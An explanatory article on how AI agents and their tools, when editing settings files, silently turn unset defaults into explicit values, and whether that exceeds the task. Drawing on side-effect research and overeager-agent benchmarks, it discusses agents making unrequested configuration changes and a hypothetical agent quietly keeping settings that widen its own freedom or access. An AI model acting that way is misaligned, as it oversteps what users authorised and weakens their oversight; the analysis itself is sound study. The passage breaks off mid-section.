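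However, stating a requirement protects it only partly. A model told to "make the text easy to skim" may follow that instruction less well after an update, whereas a program with a pinned timeout will keep using the same value. Compliance with stated requirements also got worse in some cases, though less often than with unstated ones.

Adding requirements to a prompt can also make a model less likely to follow each one, whereas a program applies every entry in its settings file. When Yang and colleagues gave models one requirement at a time, average accuracy was 98.7%. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, it fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, so on average GPT-4o missed about three requirements and Llama about four. Some requirements conflicted, but accuracy also fell for many that had no obvious conflict. A redundant requirement can therefore make a model miss one that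 the developer needed.

The researchers tried a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to include. With Llama 3.3, it raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, partly by dropping requirements the model was likely to meet anyway.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may cope much better with 19 requirements at once. The study also used only 60 requirements and artificial prompts, and didn't follow real developers at work. The finding about updates is likely to last longer than the exact percentages, because retraining a model can always change what it does when nobody has specified anything.

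Yang and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefit of pinning without filling the prompt. A developer keeps a full list of requirements outside the prompt and tests all of them whenever the model or the prompt changes. If the app's descriptions stop being easy to skim after an update, the developer learns this from the tests and can add the instruction. Until then, the prompt can leave the requirement out, and the list still records that somebody wanted it.

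## How an agent's edit turns an unset setting into an explicit one

Tests rarely catch an extra entry in a settings file, though they can catch a requirement that is missing from a prompt. Sometimes the language model adds the entry by writing more than the task needs. In other cases, the model specifies exactly the right change and the tool adds the entry, so improving the model wouldn't prevent it.

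### Reading everything and sending it back

Many services fill in the defaults when a client reads its settings, so that the client can see the values in force. This causes trouble in a *read-modify-write* edit, in which the client fetches a whole object, changes part of it and sends the whole object back. Suppose a server has stored only a log level:

```
{"log_level": "info"}
```

A user asks an agent to change it to `debug`:

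1. The agent requests the settings, and the server returns `{"log_level": "info", "timeout": 30}`.
2. The agent changes `info` to `debug` and touches nothing else.
3. The agent sends back `{"log_level": "debug", "timeout": 30}`.
4. The server stores both values.

The agent edited only the field that the user named, but the timeout is now explicit. If the agent compares what it received with what it sent, it will find only the edit the user asked for. Only someone who can see what the server stored before the edit can tell that the timeout changed too.

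The same thing can happen inside a single command. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal AI agents, and `openclaw config set` changes one entry in its settings file. According to OpenClaw's *fix(cli): use raw config instead of runtime-merged config in config set/unset*, the command used to start from the configuration in memory, which already included the program's defaults, and write all of it to the file. Setting or unsetting any value therefore copied defaults into the file. In a comment, a developer mentions that the command could also overwrite the entire configuration with defaults if the program can't read the file.

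The command now starts from a copy of the user's own file. One of the new tests begins with a file that contains only a port number:

```
{"gateway": {"port": 18789}}
```

After the test sets the authentication mode, the file should contain the port and the new entry:

```
{"gateway": {"port": 18789, "auth": {"mode": "token"}}}
```

The test also checks that five settings with defaults, including the choice of model, are still absent. Before the fix, an agent could type the right command and still end up with extra entries.

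The usual remedy for read-modify-write is a partial update. The agent sends only `{"log_level": "debug"}` as a merge patch, or sends a whole object with a field mask. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* recommends `config.patch` for partial changes and `config.apply` only for replacing the entire configuration. But `config.patch` saves every value in the patch, even one that equals the default, so it helps only if the model omits the timeout. ClawHub's *configure OpenClaw*, a set of instructions for agents, therefore tells them to send a minimal patch with only the changed fields.

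### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Server-Side Apply, the Kubernetes method that can hand a pod count over to an autoscaler, combines partial updates with a record of which client manages each field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, a client sends only the fields it is meant to set, along with a name that identifies it as a *field manager*. Kubernetes rejects a change to another manager's field unless the client forces the change. If a manager leaves out a field it sent last time, and no other manager manages that field, Kubernetes deletes the field or resets it to its default.

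Suppose the log level and the timeout belong to a Kubernetes object. A team has applied `log_level: info` and `timeout: 30` under the manager name `kubectl`, which Kubernetes' command-line tool uses by default. An agent now tries to change the log level:

| What the agent applies | Manager name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `log_level: debug` | `kubectl` | The log level changes, and the team's timeout entry disappears |
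| `log_level: debug` | `agent` | Kubernetes rejects the change as a conflict |
| `log_level: debug`, forced | `agent` | The log level changes, and the team still manages the timeout |
| `log_level: debug` and `timeout: 30`, forced | `agent` | The log level changes, and the team and the agent both manage the timeout |

A merge patch with one field changes only that field, but in Server-Side Apply, a manager gives up a field it previously set by leaving it out. An agent that uses the team's manager name can therefore erase a value the team set on purpose. If the agent uses its own manager name, it can't erase the value by omitting the field.

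In the last row, the agent has made the timeout harder to unset. If the team later deletes its own timeout line to follow the default, the value stays at 30 because the agent still manages it.

Field ownership doesn't prevent explicit defaults either. Kubernetes reports a conflict only when the values differ. If the team had left the timeout unset and the agent had sent `timeout: 30`, Kubernetes would have accepted the entry and recorded the agent as the field's manager. `kubectl get` hides this record unless the user adds `--show-managed-fields`.

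### Writing the file again from scratch

An agent can also ignore the existing text and generate a whole new file. It might work from a schema that lists every setting the program accepts, from a template, or from what the model remembers of similar files. Suppose the file starts like this:

```
# Logs rotate nightly, see runbook
log_level: info
```

After the agent regenerates it, the file might contain:

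```
log_level: debug
timeout: 30
retries: 3
```

The edit removed a comment and added two settings. If the model learned an old default, the edit does damage immediately. For example, if the current version of the program uses a default timeout of 10, a line that looks like a harmless default raises it to 30.

DataRobot, a company that sells software for building AI applications, has a rule against regenerating files. Its command-line tool has to edit two files that people write and review themselves. DataRobot's *Editing user-owned files* tells the tool's developers to "re-emit, never regenerate". In practice, the tool follows these steps:

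1. It reads the file and parses it into a tree of entries, with their comments attached.
2. It changes one key in the tree.
3. It writes the same tree back to the file.

A setting with no entry isn't in the tree, so the tool writes nothing for it. DataRobot forbids loading the file into a fixed structure, with one slot for each known setting, and writing that structure out. It warns that this silently drops comments, unknown keys and the order of the entries. This approach can also add entries, because an empty slot may contain a 0 or an empty string that the program then saves.

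DataRobot's tool won't edit some files, such as one that contains `timeout: 60` and, further down, `timeout: 30`. Deleting either line leaves the timeout set by the other. The developers have to give the user a remedy that fits the particular problem, since "remove that line" would fix some files and break others.

These rules apply to ordinary code, which makes the same edit every time. An agent can get much of the benefit from a tool that changes one named key or replaces an exact piece of text, as Claude Code's Edit tool does. When a model rewrites the whole file, it has to leave out what was absent as well as copy what was there, and the smaller model in Davineni's experiment almost always changed something unrelated.

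Lists have their own version of the problem. Suppose a program shows the columns "title", "author" and "date" by default, and a user asks an agent to add "status". The agent could write out all four:

```
columns: [title, author, date, status]
```

If the developers later add a "language" column to the default list, this user won't get it. WordPress's *class WP_View_Config_Data {}* warns plugin developers about this. It recommends `merge()`, which adds to the built-in list, and offers `replace()` for plugins that need the list to contain an exact set of members.

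### Tools that require every argument

Many agents change settings by calling a function that a developer has defined, such as `update_settings`. The definition includes a schema for the function's arguments. If the schema requires a timeout, the model has to supply one.

OpenAI's *strict mode* ensures that a function call matches its schema, and the company recommends that developers always turn it on. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer who uses strict mode must mark every field as required. If the timeout's type is integer, a model that wants to change only the log level still has to give a number:

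```
{"log_level": "debug", "timeout": 30}
```

To make the timeout optional, the developer also allows null as a type. In OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company explains that the model still returns a value for each parameter, but null can now stand for a missing one:

```
{"log_level": "debug", "timeout": null}
```

The application then has to drop the null before saving. Otherwise a merge patch, such as OpenClaw's `config.patch`, would delete any timeout already in the file.

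Allowing null also gives the model only two ways to express three intentions:

| What the user wants | Timeout must be an integer | Timeout can be an integer or null |
|---|---|---|
| Set the timeout to 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Leave the timeout alone | Some number | null |
| Remove the timeout entry | Some number | null |

A developer can avoid this by having the function accept a list of changes instead of a complete set of values:

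```
{"changes": [{"action": "set", "key": "log_level", "value": "debug"}]}
```

Every field in the schema is present, as strict mode requires, but the timeout doesn't appear in the call. To remove the timeout, the model would add a change with the action `unset` and a null value.

OpenAI's `strict` option is itself a setting whose absence matters. OpenAI has two main interfaces for calling its models, and they treat a missing `strict` differently:

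| `strict` in the function definition | Responses | Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | OpenAI converts the schema to strict mode if it can, and otherwise uses non-strict mode | Non-strict |
| `true` | Strict; OpenAI rejects an incompatible schema | Strict; OpenAI rejects an incompatible schema |
| `false` | Non-strict | Non-strict |

In OpenAI's Responses API, omitting `strict` isn't equivalent to setting it to either `true` or `false`. If a developer marks the timeout as optional and omits `strict`, the API may convert the schema to strict mode, where every field is required. GPT-6 Astra supports function calls only through Responses, so developers who use it need to know about this conversion. They can set `strict: false` to keep arguments optional, but OpenAI then makes only a best effort to match the schema.

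A model may not return null even when the schema allows it. uriva (2024) reported that a model filled optional fields with empty strings and similar values. In the forum thread *Can't emulate optional properties with Structured Outputs*, a developer using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o couldn't get null for a temperature unit in strict mode, regardless of the prompt. With strict mode off, the model returned null. Both are individual reports about old models, so they aren't good evidence of how current models behave.

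The schema may have been part of the forum developer's problem. The developer adapted an OpenAI example in which the unit's type can be a string or null, but the list of allowed values contains only the two temperature units. Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must be on that list whatever its type, so null is invalid. Developers can add null to the list to be safe.

Strict checking can allow optional fields. dottxt, a company that makes software for constraining models' output, describes a schema for sales leads with three required fields and three optional ones. Its software guarantees the required fields and checks the optional ones only when they appear. If the model has no information about a company's size, the output omits that field.

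### Programs that save every value

Some programs write all their settings to a file whenever the user saves one of them. An agent that changes one setting through such a program also makes the others explicit.

Espressif, which makes chips for internet-connected devices, had this problem in the tools that developers use to configure its software. The tools store a project's settings in a file called sdkconfig. Espressif's *Default Values and Their Inference* gives an example with two options. Option A is on by default. Option B is 42 by default if A is on, and 0 if A is off. A user who had chosen neither would still get a file with both values:

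```
CONFIG_A=y
CONFIG_B=42
```

The tools treated every value in the file as the user's choice, so if the user then turned A off, B stayed at 42 instead of changing to 0. Making an unset setting explicit can cause harm even without a new release or another layer, because one setting's default can depend on another's value.

Espressif now marks the values that nobody chose:

```
# default:
CONFIG_A=y
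# default:
CONFIG_B=42
```

The file still lists every value, which is convenient for readers, but it also shows which ones were explicitly set. The markers also affect precedence. A project can keep its own starting values in a second file, confusingly named sdkconfig.defaults, and Espressif's tools treat those values as user-set. If that file sets B to 60, the 60 overrides a 42 that has the marker but not a 42 without it.

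An agent could therefore change every setting in the file from unset to explicit by deleting comments that look useless. All the values would stay the same, and a check for added or missing settings would not detect the change.

A value marked as a default doesn't automatically change when the default does. If Espressif changes an option's default from 42 to 100, the tools report the mismatch but keep using 42, to avoid changing existing projects. The user can switch to the new value, and the variable `KCONFIG_DEFAULTS_POLICY` controls whether the tools use the old default, use the new one, or prompt the user to choose.

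Another remedy is to save fewer values. Henningsen set out a rule for MongoDB Shell, a command-line program for working with databases, in *Store only non-default config values in config file*. The program stores a setting only if the file already contained it or the user explicitly set it, so everyone else gets any new default. Despite the title, this rule keeps a default that the user chose deliberately. MongoDB lists the change as fixed in version 0.15.0.

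In *fix(settings): Use schema defaults and only save overrides*, galz10 (2025), a developer of Google's command-line AI agent Gemini CLI, at first proposed that the program compare each setting with its default and save only those that differed. In the suggested test, a user turns on Vim mode, a style of keyboard control that is off by default, then turns it off again, and the settings file should end up empty.

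This works with one settings file, but Gemini CLI also has a file for each project, which takes precedence over the user's own. Suppose a user has turned Vim mode on everywhere and wants it off in one project:

| Rule for saving | Project file | Vim mode in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Save values that differ from the default | `{}` | On |
| Save values that the user set | `{"vimMode": false}` | Off |

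Under the first rule, if the user turns Vim mode off, the program discards the choice because it matches the built-in default. Pydantic's `exclude_defaults` would also drop this value, while `exclude_unset` would keep it because the user set it. galz10 later removed the code that discarded defaults and added a test for a project that resets a value to its default. A maintainer closed the Gemini CLI proposal without merging it, under a policy for old proposals from team members.

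### Resetting a setting by writing its default

Sometimes a user asks for a setting to go back to its default. Suppose the project file contains:

```
log_level: info
timeout: 45
```

If the user says "reset the timeout", an agent might look up the default and write it:

```
log_level: info
timeout: 30
```

But resetting normally means removing the entry:

```
log_level: info
```

Once the entry is removed, any timeout in the organisation layer can take effect again. A request such as "set the timeout to the default" is more ambiguous, because the user might want the value fixed at 30. An agent can remove the entry and tell the user which value now applies, so the user can ask for a fixed number if they want one.

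The agent also needs a way to remove an entry. If a tool has only a `set` command, the agent can only write a value. OpenClaw has a `config unset` command, and a null in `config.patch` also deletes an entry. In Server-Side Apply, a manager can give up a field that it applied earlier, but it needs a different kind of request to remove a field that it has never applied.

Even a proper removal command can fail to leave a setting unset. OpenClaw's *CLI/Config* fixed a case in which a user unset a key and the program put it back with its default value when it saved the file. The program now passes a list of removed keys to the code that writes the file, so their defaults can't reappear.

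Developers can test for this mistake by giving the agent a file that has no timeout, asking it to set the timeout to 45, and then asking it to reset the timeout. The final file should be the same as the original.

### Deleting a default that somebody wanted to keep

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a team's supplier sometimes takes 25 seconds to answer, so the team has pinned the timeout at its current default:

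```
log_level: info
timeout: 30
```

Someone asks an agent to tidy the configuration. The agent sees that the timeout is set to 30, which is the default, and deletes the line as redundant. The deletion has no effect until a new release lowers the default to 10 and the supplier's slower responses start to fail.

No comparison with the default can tell the agent whether the line is redundant. An accidental explicit default and a deliberate one contain the same text, so the agent needs evidence about why someone wrote it. The simplest is a comment:

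```
timeout: 30  # supplier can take 25 s; keep even if the default changes
```

The version history may also help show whether the timeout was deliberate. If it was added in an edit called "Fix supplier errors", somebody probably wanted it. If it was added with twenty other defaults in an edit about log levels, it may well be an accident.

Tools can also label their own entries. When DataRobot's command-line tool adds an identifier to a user's file, it puts the comment "managed by the CLI" on the same line, so that the comment disappears if someone deletes the entry. An agent with a good reason to write a default could leave a similar note explaining why. A later agent then wouldn't have to guess why the value was set, provided the note is accurate.

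### Why tests and reviewers miss the change

Tests of the program's behaviour usually pass, as in the original log-level example. A reviewer who looks up the default will find the number is right. The line may look helpful, since it shows which timeout applies.

Some tools report only changes to the values in effect, which makes the extra entry harder to see. After a successful edit, OpenClaw's `config.patch` returns `changedPaths`, a list of only the settings whose values changed in the running program. Suppose an agent sends a new log level together with `timeout: 30`, the default. The file gains a timeout entry, but `changedPaths` should list only the log level. Someone who relies on that list to review the edit won't learn that the timeout was added.

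A text diff shows the new line, but the line is easy to overlook when much else has changed, as with one extra timeout in a regenerated file of 300 lines. DataRobot points out that rewriting a file with different line endings makes every line appear as a change, so its tool restores the original line endings.

A program can check for unrequested entries directly. Let K(p) be the set of settings that have an entry in file p, and let R be the set of settings that the user asked to change. The unrequested presence flips are

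(K(before) △ K(after)) ∖ R

where △ selects the settings that appear in exactly one of the two files. In the log-level example, K(before) is {log_level}, K(after) is {log_level, timeout} and R is {log_level}, so the result is {timeout}. The check works in both directions, because a deleted timeout would give the same result.

The check needs the stored file, not a version with defaults filled in. It also misses Espressif's markers, because a setting has an entry whether or not it has a marker, and it doesn't look inside lists. Someone has to determine R from the user's request, which is easy for "change the log level" and difficult for "make the service more reliable". When R is difficult to determine, a tool could show the flips to a reviewer instead of rejecting the edit.

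A useful second test is to have the agent change a setting and then change it back. If it changes `info` to `debug` and back, the file should be identical to the original. An added timeout, a lost comment or a missing `# default:` marker will show up as a difference.

### Documented cases involving AI agents

Few published cases involve an AI agent making this mistake in real use. The closest is OpenClaw's `config set` bug, because it affected a platform built for agents, but the command itself added the defaults and would have done the same for a person. In the 2024 reports about optional fields, a model did add the extra values, but to structured responses rather than settings.

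In the Gemini CLI case, an AI reviewer missed the opposite mistake. galz10's first version, which never reached users, would have deleted explicit defaults. Google's Gemini Code Assist called it "a great improvement" for keeping configuration files clean, and raised only one potential problem, with how the code detected non-default values.

There appears to be no public report of an outage that began when an agent added an explicit default. Such outages may be rare, because most defaults seldom change and many programs have only one layer of configuration. They would also be hard to trace back to the edit.

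## Is an unrequested switch from unset to explicit a fault?

An agent that adds `timeout: 30` while changing the log level may never cause an outage, and sometimes the tool adds the line without the model's involvement. So it isn't obvious that the agent has done anything wrong. The case against it has four steps:

1. The agent had permission to change only what the request needs.
2. Leaving a setting unset can carry a decision, namely to follow whoever maintains the default.
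3. Writing the default out replaces that decision with a fixed value.
4. So the agent exceeded its task, even if nothing visible changed.

There are reasonable objections to every step, and the first two need rewording.

### How much a request permits

People who hand over a task expect the agent to work out some of it alone. OpenAI wants its models to fill in the details of underspecified requests while carefully controlling side effects. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may get them into the habit of approving everything. Most users who ask an agent to change the log level would also want it to fix a missing quotation mark that stops the program from reading its settings file.

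*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to define where this latitude ends for coding agents. Its grading instructions refer to an "effective mandate", meaning whatever a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. Graders must also consider whether the task strictly required an action, and the instructions list unrequested configuration changes as an example of overeager behaviour.

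Those two tests can disagree. Suppose the log level has a comment beside it:

```
log_level: info  # info is enough for now
```

After the change to `debug`, the comment is wrong. The request doesn't strictly require updating it, but a reasonable user would probably consider that part of the job. The rule "only what the request needs" is therefore too strict. A better rule is that the agent may also change what a reasonable user would take the request to include.

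The extra timeout fails both tests, because the log level doesn't depend on it. The answer would be different if the request were "make this service more reliable", which plausibly covers timeouts, or "write out all the settings so that new staff can read them", which asks for explicit defaults. It would also be different if the agent's only tool rejected any call without a timeout. The line would then be necessary in a sense, and the tool's designer would deserve most of the blame, but the agent should still mention adding it.

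People almost never list what should stay the same, so the lack of an instruction to leave the timeout alone isn't permission to change it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) connects this omission with the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty in AI that a full specification of a change also has to cover everything that doesn't change. If silence counted as permission, a user who asked for one edit would have permitted almost any other edit to the file.

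### Two identical files

Suppose a web team and a payroll team each have a settings file that sets a log level but no timeout. The web team discussed the timeout last year and left it out on purpose, so that its service would use whatever default the program's developers chose. The payroll team has never heard of the setting. An agent adds `timeout: 30` to both files.

The agent has overturned the web team's decision, but the payroll team had never made one. Most unset settings are probably like the payroll team's, since a large program has far more settings than its users will ever read about.

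Shah and colleagues studied what an agent can learn about people's wishes from the state it finds things in. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot finds the vase intact in a room where Alice has been walking. It can infer that she took care to avoid it, because otherwise the vase would probably be broken.

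Their algorithm describes Alice's preferences with a set of weights θ, for example on broken vases and on standing on carpets. For each θ, it considers the histories τ that could have ended in the observed state, and it picks the weights that make that state most likely:

θ* = argmax over θ of ln Σ p(τ | θ), summing over every τ that ends in the observed state

The robot learns little about carpets this way, because the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that would have shown wear if people had walked on it. Because it is pristine, the robot can infer that they kept off it deliberately. So a state is evidence of a preference only if the opposite preference would have left a different state.

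The web team's decision to leave the timeout unset and the payroll team's ignorance of the setting produce the same file, so an agent can't tell from the missing timeout which team it is dealing with. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method of inferring preferences from the state of the world beyond simple grid worlds, and taught a simulated robot a skill from a single snapshot of another robot performing it. For a settings file, traces of a decision are more likely to survive in comments and version history than in the absence of a setting.

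A missing timeout does count against the possibility that the team wants it fixed at 30. Suppose that out of 100 teams, 5 have decided to follow the default, 90 have never thought about it, and 5 want the timeout fixed at 30 and have written it down. For the 95 files with no timeout, an agent that assumes the team decided to follow the default will be wrong 90 times, while an agent that assumes the team wants 30 fixed will be wrong all 95 times.

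It would also be a mistake to conclude that the payroll team's timeout is free for the agent to change. One of Shah and colleagues' own tests shows why. They put a vase where Alice had no reason to walk but the robot did. None of Alice's sensible routes would have broken it, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Two simpler methods that just penalised changes left it intact. (The failure occurs when the robot knows where Alice started. If she might have started anywhere, some of the possible histories do include broken vases.)

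The payroll team may also depend on the default more than the web team does. If the developers cut it to 10 seconds, someone on the web team might notice that their service still waits 30, but nobody on the payroll team is watching theirs.

So the second step should make a weaker claim about decisions. An unset setting follows whatever default its maintainers choose, whether or not anyone decided that it should, and an agent usually can't tell whether anyone did. The extra line stops the setting from following the default for both teams, but only the web team had actually decided that it should.

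### A difference that may never show

Even so, if the default never changes and no other layer sets a timeout, the line will never affect anything. It seems odd to call something a fault if it has no consequences.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, offer a way to measure such consequences. They wanted to discourage agents from needless disruption without listing every possible kind, so they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward:

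total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the agent has moved things from a baseline, and β sets how much that counts. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, because it loses little reward by taking the detour. It will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because it can't get the reward otherwise.

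Their measure, *relative reachability*, asks how much harder the agent has made it to get to other states. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the world is already in state s, and γ to the power of n if getting there from x takes n steps, where γ is at most 1. Then d is the average over all states s of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

As a toy case, suppose a file can be in only two states, with or without the timeout line, and adding or deleting the line takes one step. With γ = 0.9, adding the line lowers the reachability of the original state from 1 to 0.9. It also makes the other state easier to reach, but only reductions count, so the penalty is (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. With γ = 1, which ignores the number of steps, the penalty is 0. By this measure, the extra line is barely a side effect, since anyone can delete it.

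This is a good reason not to exaggerate the fault, but the toy case leaves out two things. First, people will delete the line only if they know it's a mistake, and the file no longer shows that the timeout was ever unset. Second, the harm can come later. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it stays intact until it reaches the end and breaks. To catch such delayed effects, they compare how events would unfold from each state if the agent did nothing more. An explicit timeout of 30 can also cause harm later, if a new release cuts the default to 10. If customers then lose orders because long waits tie up connections, deleting the line won't bring the orders back.

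The choice of baseline matters too. Shah and colleagues tested a method that penalised any change from the features of the starting state. In a room with a toy train running around a track, the robot immediately broke the train, because that kept the train in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem in a sushi restaurant, where a penalty based on the starting state gives an agent a reason to take a dish off the belt before a customer can eat it.

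An agent that tries to keep every effective value constant has the same incentive to pin settings. With `timeout: 30` in the file, the timeout will stay at 30 through every future release, just as the broken train stays in one place. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. By that baseline, if a new release changes the default to 10, a timeout that stays at 30 is a side effect and one that moves to 10 is not. This supports the third step. The agent has replaced "whatever the developers recommend" with "30", even though the value is the same today.

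### The case for pinning

An agent that writes out default values might be helping its user. A new colleague can read the timeout in the file instead of looking it up in the documentation for the right version of the software. A scientist who reruns an analysis in two years needs the original settings, and the defaults may have changed by then.

For this reason, programmers often pin the versions of the libraries their projects use. A project might accept any 4.x version of a library. When npm, which installs JavaScript libraries, picks version 4.2.1, it records that number in a separate *lock file*, and colleagues who install from that file also get 4.2.1.

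But npm keeps the developer's flexible request ("any 4.x") and the exact version ("4.2.1") in different files, so anyone can still see what the developer asked for and update the lock file later. A program could do the same with settings by saving its effective values in a separate record for each run, which would make the run reproducible and leave the timeout unset.

Pinning a value is also a decision with a downside, because the project no longer gets improvements to the default. If an agent has a good reason to pin a value, it can tell the user. After changing the log level, it might write: "The timeout is unset and currently defaults to 30 seconds. I can set it to 30 explicitly if you want it to stay the same after updates." The user can safely ignore this offer.

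Mixing the pin into the requested edit makes the edit harder to review, even if all the tests pass. Contieri (2026), in *AI Coding Tip 042*, describes asking an AI to fix one validation rule and also getting renamed variables, two altered rules and a rewritten class. The reviewer then can't separate the requested change from the extras, and if an extra causes a bug, there is no ticket explaining it and no test written for it. He recommends moving the extras to a separate task. A single timeout line burdens the reviewer much less, but a separate edit would let the user undo the pin without also undoing the log level change.

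### A user who would have said yes

Suppose Priya asks for a new log level, and the agent also pins the timeout. She had been planning to pin it before the next release and would have agreed at once if asked. She seems to have little reason to complain.

Suppose Omar makes the same request about an identical file and gets the same edit, but would have refused it if asked. The agent had the same information in both cases, so if it was careless with Omar, it was just as careless with Priya and was lucky.

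The comparison is weaker if the agent knows, for example, that Priya has pinned the timeout in her last ten projects, because a reasonable user in her position might expect it in the eleventh. Even then, the agent is only predicting her choice, and a prediction doesn't count as a decision under OpenAI's current Spec. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes allows a model to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, so the agent could suggest pinning the timeout in one sentence and Priya could agree.

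Telling the user afterwards is worse than asking first, but much better than silence. If the agent reports "I also added `timeout: 30`", Omar can delete the line before it does any harm. But reporting the edit doesn't make it authorized. Under the audit instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a grader scores what the agent did without considering how honestly the agent described it.

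The fourth step, that the agent exceeded its task, therefore holds for an ordinary request to change the log level, though the excess is usually small. It doesn't hold if the request covers the timeout, or if the user has given the agent good reason to think so.

### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

The October 2025 Model Spec has separate rules for an agent's scope and its side effects, and an unrequested switch from unset to explicit looks more serious under the scope rules. An agent must keep to the scope it shares with the user, and OpenAI adds that "No exceptions apply", even if a further action seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would substantially improve the result, the agent should say so and seek approval.

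Users don't formally agree on a scope for a one-line edit, but OpenAI also allows a product's design to establish one. In its example, a user has turned on automatic code changes and asks for a fix to a memory leak in one function. The model fixes the leak and reports what it changed. By analogy, an agent working on the log level should not add a line for the timeout, even a harmless one.

The rule on side effects is a matter of degree. Agents should minimise them, especially irreversible ones, and favour actions that are easy to undo. An extra line in a text file is milder than OpenAI's examples, which include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. But OpenAI also wants to avoid bad surprises, which it defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow. A pinned value is easy to remove, but it can last for years because nobody knows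 it's there.

The audit instructions similarly use separate scores for how far the agent went beyond its mandate and for the impact of its unauthorised actions, including whether they are reversible and which systems they affect. An unneeded `timeout: 30` in a hobby project should get a low score on both. Adding `automountServiceAccountToken: true` to a Kubernetes pod is also a one-line edit, but its impact is much greater if it restores a credential that an administrator had removed.

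In the October 2026 edition, the principle on side effects is a user-level default, so a user can explicitly relax it, for example by telling the agent to write out any defaults it finds useful. Mowshowitz was sad to see the principle lose its root-level status, though he reports that Claude Opus found no functional change, given what users could already do. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to Newsroom America. KIberblick reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently. A timeout is rarely sensitive, so this rule probably wouldn't require the agent to ask in most cases, but it also gives the agent no reason to add the line.

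### Mistake, careless overreach or misaligned aim

Agents can exceed a task for different reasons. In a *mistake*, the agent tries to stay within the request but fails, perhaps because it doesn't know that its tool writes out every default. In *careless overreach*, the agent could have recognised that the timeout was outside the request, but adds the timeout line without considering whether the user wants it. With a *misaligned aim*, the agent adds the line to advance a goal the user doesn't share, such as keeping its own access to a system.

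OpenAI's 2025 Spec separated misaligned goals from execution errors, but counted misunderstandings as misaligned goals. Its example was an assistant that deletes every file after a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". An agent that thinks "update the settings" means "produce a complete settings file" would belong in the same category, although it has no hidden purpose. The 2026 edition groups misaligned goals and execution errors together as failures originating with the model, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

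The same `timeout: 30` could come from any of these causes, so an investigator needs other evidence:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent's own command contains only the log level, or the extra line disappears when it uses a different tool |
| Careless overreach | The agent writes out many kinds of default, and stops when the user tells it to change nothing else |
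| Misaligned aim | The agent writes out only values that serve one purpose, leaves them out of its report, or restores them after the user removes them |

Some evidence suggests that overreach can depend on how clearly the user states the limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu et al., 2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions beyond what the user had authorised. When the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, Claude Code never exceeded it in the paired scenarios. Removing that statement and changing nothing else raised the rate to 17.1%. The same change raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model that the compared agents shared.

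Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem of authorisation, not ability. The result fits that view, because the same agent could stay within limits when it could read them. But they also argue that an agent given an explicit scope only matches its actions to that text and stops working out the boundaries itself. The test covered out-of-scope actions in general, so the rate for unrequested defaults could be higher or lower.

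Unrequested changes are also too common to be much evidence of a hidden aim. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents made unintended changes inside the body of the code in up to 59% of cases, and modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. They almost always left public interfaces intact, so the changes were in code that other programs don't use directly. According to *SNARE* (2026), the usual benchmarks for coding agents count a run as a success even if it had side effects outside the task. If developers train agents against similar tests, the training does little to discourage these changes.

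Suppose an agent has a misaligned aim in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and always adds an explicit default in that session, while 10% of ordinary sessions also produce one. Of the roughly 101 sessions with an unrequested default, only one would involve the misaligned aim. An investigator could learn more by changing the program's default. If the program normally asks before it runs a command, an agent that habitually writes out defaults will add `ask_before_running: true`. An agent that wants more freedom will leave that line out, and will write out the default only when it is `false`.

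## What experiments show about how models handle missing values

An agent may also write out a default because it handles missing values badly. Suppose again that an agent changes the log level in a file with no timeout. Three abilities would help it to leave the timeout unset:

- *Noticing*: it can tell that the file has no timeout entry.
- *Understanding*: it knows what the missing entry means, for example that the program will look for a timeout in another layer.
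- *Reproducing*: after the edit, the file still has no timeout entry.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A tool that replaces a single piece of text leaves unset settings elsewhere in the file unset, even if the model never identified them. Another model might correctly explain that the timeout is unset and then add `timeout: 30` as a supposed improvement.

No published experiment appears to measure all three on settings. Davineni's Kubernetes test comes closest, but it counts all unrelated changes together. Most of the other evidence comes from poems, code changes, medical notes, function calls and long documents, so applying it to settings files involves some guesswork.

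### Finding removed lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is a very simple test of whether models notice missing text. It gave a model an original text and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked it to list exactly the missing lines. For poems, the prompt said that someone was reciting from memory and might have skipped some lines. The 4,302 items come from poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). A short program could solve all of them by comparing the two versions.

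The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the listed lines that were really missing, and *recall*, the share of the missing lines that the model listed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

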